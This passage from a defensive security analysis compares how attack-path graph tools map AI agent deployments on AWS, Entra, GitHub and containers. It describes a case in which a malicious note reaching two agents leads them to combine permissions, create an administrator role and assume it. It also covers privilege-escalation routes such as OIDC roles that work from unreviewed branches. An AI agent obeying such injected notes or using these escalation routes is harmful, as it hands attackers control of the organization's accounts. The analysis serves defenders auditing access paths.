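| Deny | AWSHound ignores it |

Both choices add edges, so the result over-approximates what a principal can do under such policies. AWSHound records conditions on the edge, so a reviewer can treat them as guards.

SpecterOps demonstrates this in an organization it built with planted routes. One route starts with a user in a development account whose only permission is to update functions with a particular tag. The route passes through staging and production and ends in control of the management account, which governs the whole organization. The edge into staging requires the caller to supply a value called an external ID. The role that needs the ID can read it from AWS's parameter store, so the requirement would stop an outsider but not someone who had already reached that role.

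Thus AWSHound keeps a possible edge where the Entra Agents extension would drop it. If a reviewer loads both data sets into one graph, finding no path is stronger evidence that none exists in the AWS part than in the Microsoft part. However, AWSHound draws no edges to an encryption key if the collector can't read the key's policy, and it omits access to keys from other accounts. Skipping the collector for organization-wide policies may instead cause AWSHound to report access that those policies block.

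### Traversable and composite edges in practice

AWSHound has 156 kinds of edge, but only 36 are traversable, meaning an attacker can gain access by following them. When a role's trust policy names a user, the graph contains an AWS_Trusts edge, but the path finder doesn't follow it because the user also needs permission to assume the role. If the user has that permission too, the graph adds a traversable AWS_CanAssumeRole edge. An attached policy likewise gets a non-traversable edge, since a permissions boundary may have cancelled its effect.

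Edges that give access only to data, such as decrypting with a key, are also non-traversable. This works when searching for accounts to take over, but a reviewer using only the path finder could miss an agent's access to confidential data and would need a separate query to find it.

Stored secrets cause a more serious gap. AWSHound's edge for reading a stored parameter is non-traversable because reading a secret doesn't necessarily give the reader a new identity. Reading a bearer token such as K does, but AWSHound never reads parameter values, so it can't identify the parameters that contain one. Somebody who knows that a parameter holds K should add a traversable edge to K from each role that can read the parameter.

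For permissions that are dangerous together, AWSHound uses composite edges. One of these, AWS_CanCreateAndAssumeAdminRole, requires three permissions:

- create a role
- attach a policy to a role
- assume a role

A principal with all three can create a role that trusts it, give that role administrator rights, and assume it. The composite edge leads to the account node because the principal can then administer the whole account. Edges from an account to its contents are traversable, so a path can continue to a resource inside it. The composite edge records which policy supplied each permission. In the fixed-point method, this edge would correspond to a rule with three conditions.

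However, the composite edge starts at a single principal, and the permissions it requires may be split between agents. For example, one agent might be able to create roles and attach policies, while another can assume roles. A malicious note that reaches both could lead the first to create an administrator role that trusts the second, and the second to assume it. Neither agent would qualify for the edge alone, so a reviewer has to apply the rule to their combined permissions.

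These tools should be able to handle large organizations. AWSHound processed one with over 500 accounts in roughly 15 minutes, producing about 160,000 nodes and 10.5 million edges. None of the nodes represents an AI agent as such. An agent that runs as a Lambda function appears as an ordinary function, and a collector for Bedrock, AWS's service for AI models and agents, is planned.

### Cartography's agent inventory

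Cartography includes agents by importing reports from Cisco's AI bill-of-materials scanner. Cartography doesn't run the scanner itself, according to its *AIBOM Configuration*. Each report describes a container image, which is a program packaged with everything it needs to run.

The import creates a node for each detected component, such as an agent, model, prompt or tool. Cartography's *AIBOM Schema* documents edge types for using a model, using a tool and exposing a tool, plus a custom type. Each component also has an edge to the image that contains it, and each scanned source has an edge to every container running that image. If the company packaged the orchestrator O in an image, someone could query the graph to find which running containers include O and which tools its code uses.

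Cartography's agent inventory only connects components found in the same scanned source. If O and C were in separate images, it would have no edge between them, even if O often delegated to C. A "uses a tool" edge also describes the program without showing its permissions. SpecterOps similarly says that Cartography in general records that a relationship exists without evaluating whether the permissions authorize the action.

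Cartography's documentation is inconsistent about what happens when a report's image isn't in the graph yet. The configuration page describes a partial import with the source marked as unmatched. The schema page, which covers a newer report format, describes an error that stops the import. A reviewer should check how the installed version behaves, because a partial import could look like an application without any agents.

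### AIHound's credential queries

Netwrix supplies 29 saved queries with AIHound, its credential scanner. One query follows a fixed chain from an assistant to an MCP server, then to the credential the server needs, then to the AI service that accepts it. Another, called "blast radius", starts from credentials and returns everything within four edges. Netwrix's printed example of this query starts only from credentials with the risk level "critical".

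That risk level describes how a secret is stored, not what it can do. A plaintext secret is rated critical if every user of the machine can read the file and high if only the owner can. If K were in a file only its owner could read, the example query would skip it, even if it gave access to production. A reviewer should remove the risk filter and start from the credentials with the most authority.

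Even if AIHound's results were joined to the rest of the example deployment's original graph, a query with the four-edge limit would find the production bucket B but miss the ticket database Q. B is exactly four edges from K, while Q is six edges away.

### Which edges the tools document

The table compares the four tools against the edges an agent deployment needs. "Not documented" means the makers' documentation describes no such edge, which doesn't prove the tool lacks one.

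| Edge | Entra Agents extension | AWSHound | Cartography's agent inventory | AIHound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invocation | Who may invoke a Copilot Studio agent | Who may invoke a Lambda function | Agent to tool, within one source | Assistant to MCP server |
| Delegation | Agent to flow, flow to child flow | Assigning a role to a service | Not documented | Not documented |
| Acts-as | Confirmed modes only | Function or server to its role | Not documented | Not documented |
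| Credential | Connections that agents and flows use | Creating access keys, reading stored parameters | Not documented | Credential to service |
| Shared workspace | Not documented | Read and write access to buckets | Not documented | Not documented |
| Instruction file | Not documented | Not documented | Prompts as components, no edge documented | Not documented |
| Spawn | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented |
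| Guard | Not documented | Conditions stored on edges | Not documented | Not documented |

AWSHound's graph needs extra edges before it shows paths between agents through a shared workspace. Suppose the workspace W is a bucket that the research subagent R can write to and C can read. AWSHound's edges represent what a principal can do, so R has a write edge to W and C has a read edge to W. No edge leads from W to C, so there is no path from R to C. A script could use the existing read edges to add a reversed edge from the bucket to each agent that can read it.

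BeyondTrust's *Identity Security Insights 26.05*, the release notes for a competing product, comes closer. It describes a graph that connects a Bedrock agent to its knowledge base and then to the bucket that supplies the text, so a user can see who else can write to that bucket. The product also models collaboration between Bedrock agents and shows who can prompt a Copilot Studio agent through a Teams channel. For instruction files, the scanner agent-bom is a better starting point. Its *AI Infrastructure Scanning* documents a scan that finds these files in a repository, along with any packages and MCP servers they mention, but warns that finding a file doesn't prove every assistant has the skill installed.

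### What the collectors could supply for the example

Suppose that P is on GitHub, J is a GitHub Actions workflow (GitHub's own kind of build job), D is an AWS role and B is an S3 bucket. The ticket server T runs on the company's own machines. Existing collectors could then supply six of the 15 edges:

| Edges | Possible source |
|---|---|
| C→K | AIHound, if one of the AI tools it scans stores K on C's machine |
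| O→T | AIHound, if O is an assistant it supports |
| K→P | BloodHound's GitHub collector, which reads the scopes of some tokens |
| P→J, J→D | BloodHound's GitHub collector, as a single edge from P to D |
| D→B | AWSHound, with its S3 collector switched on (it is off by default) |

Someone would still have to match AIHound's node for K to GitHub's, since AIHound hides the secret value by default. After that, a search from C would reach production. A search from R would find nothing because no edge leaves R, so R would look safe. The path engine could find the full route if it had the edges R→W and W→C, but those must come from source code or from a person.

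The GitHub edge also affects human review. SpecterOps' *Repository can assume this cloud identity via OIDC federation* explains that the edge means someone who can run workflows in a repository, branch or environment can obtain a token that the cloud provider accepts. The cloud role's settings determine which branches qualify. BeyondTrust flags roles whose settings specify a repository but no branch, because a workflow on any branch can then use them.

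If D had such settings, protecting the main branch wouldn't protect production. C could add a workflow to an unreviewed branch, and that workflow could run as D without anyone approving a merge. In the guarded version of the example, this adds an edge from the unreviewed branches, U, directly to D. This is a good reason to use separate nodes for branches and to take the edge from the role's live settings, not from a diagram of the intended process.

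### Independent evidence

SpecterOps does not report how often the Entra Agents extension or AWSHound produces false paths or misses real ones. AWSHound can find routes its makers planted in the demonstration organization, but this is a weak test. Help Net Security's *SpecterOps brings AWS attack path management and AI to hybrid identity security* repeats the company's announcement and reports no test of its own.

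Outside work supports some of the modeling choices. Security Risk Advisors' *Pruning Garden Paths in AWS with Neph*, about a different AWS graph tool, also concludes that denies, boundaries, organization policies and resource policies affect how to draw the graph. Research by Datadog Security Labs and Compass Security supports the edge from a blueprint to its agent identities. NetSPI's *ADPathFinder* describes testers loading data from several collectors into BloodHound to search a network with twenty thousand users. This shows that practitioners do combine sources this way, though the data in that case covered databases and device management, not agents.

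A company could test the Entra extension in a small trial tenant. It would set up one agent that uses its maker's credentials, one that uses the caller's, a shared connection, and a flow that some users can run but not edit. Testers would try each action and compare the results with the graph's edges. An action that failed despite an edge would reveal a false edge, and one that succeeded without an edge would reveal a missing one. Compass Security's tests of who could change the new Entra objects are a useful model for this.

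### Planned and live deployments

Most of these tools can't assess a deployment that has only been planned. The Entra Agents extension reads a live tenant, and AIHound scans a computer where the assistants and their credentials are present. Cartography needs a container image that is in its graph, so a company can use it after building the software but before running it. At that stage, the graph has no edges to running containers. agent-bom can scan a repository before anything runs.

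AWSHound is a partial exception. Only its collection step contacts AWS, and its evaluation step runs offline on the saved data. In principle, a reviewer could add a planned role to that data and rerun the evaluation to see what the role would reach. SpecterOps doesn't describe this use, so the reviewer would have to test it on a role whose permissions are already known.

The company could also create the agents, roles and tokens in the live environment, then run the collectors while users and automatic triggers are still switched off. The reviewer would see the actual permissions instead of the planned ones. But K would already work, so anyone who copied it during the review could write to P.
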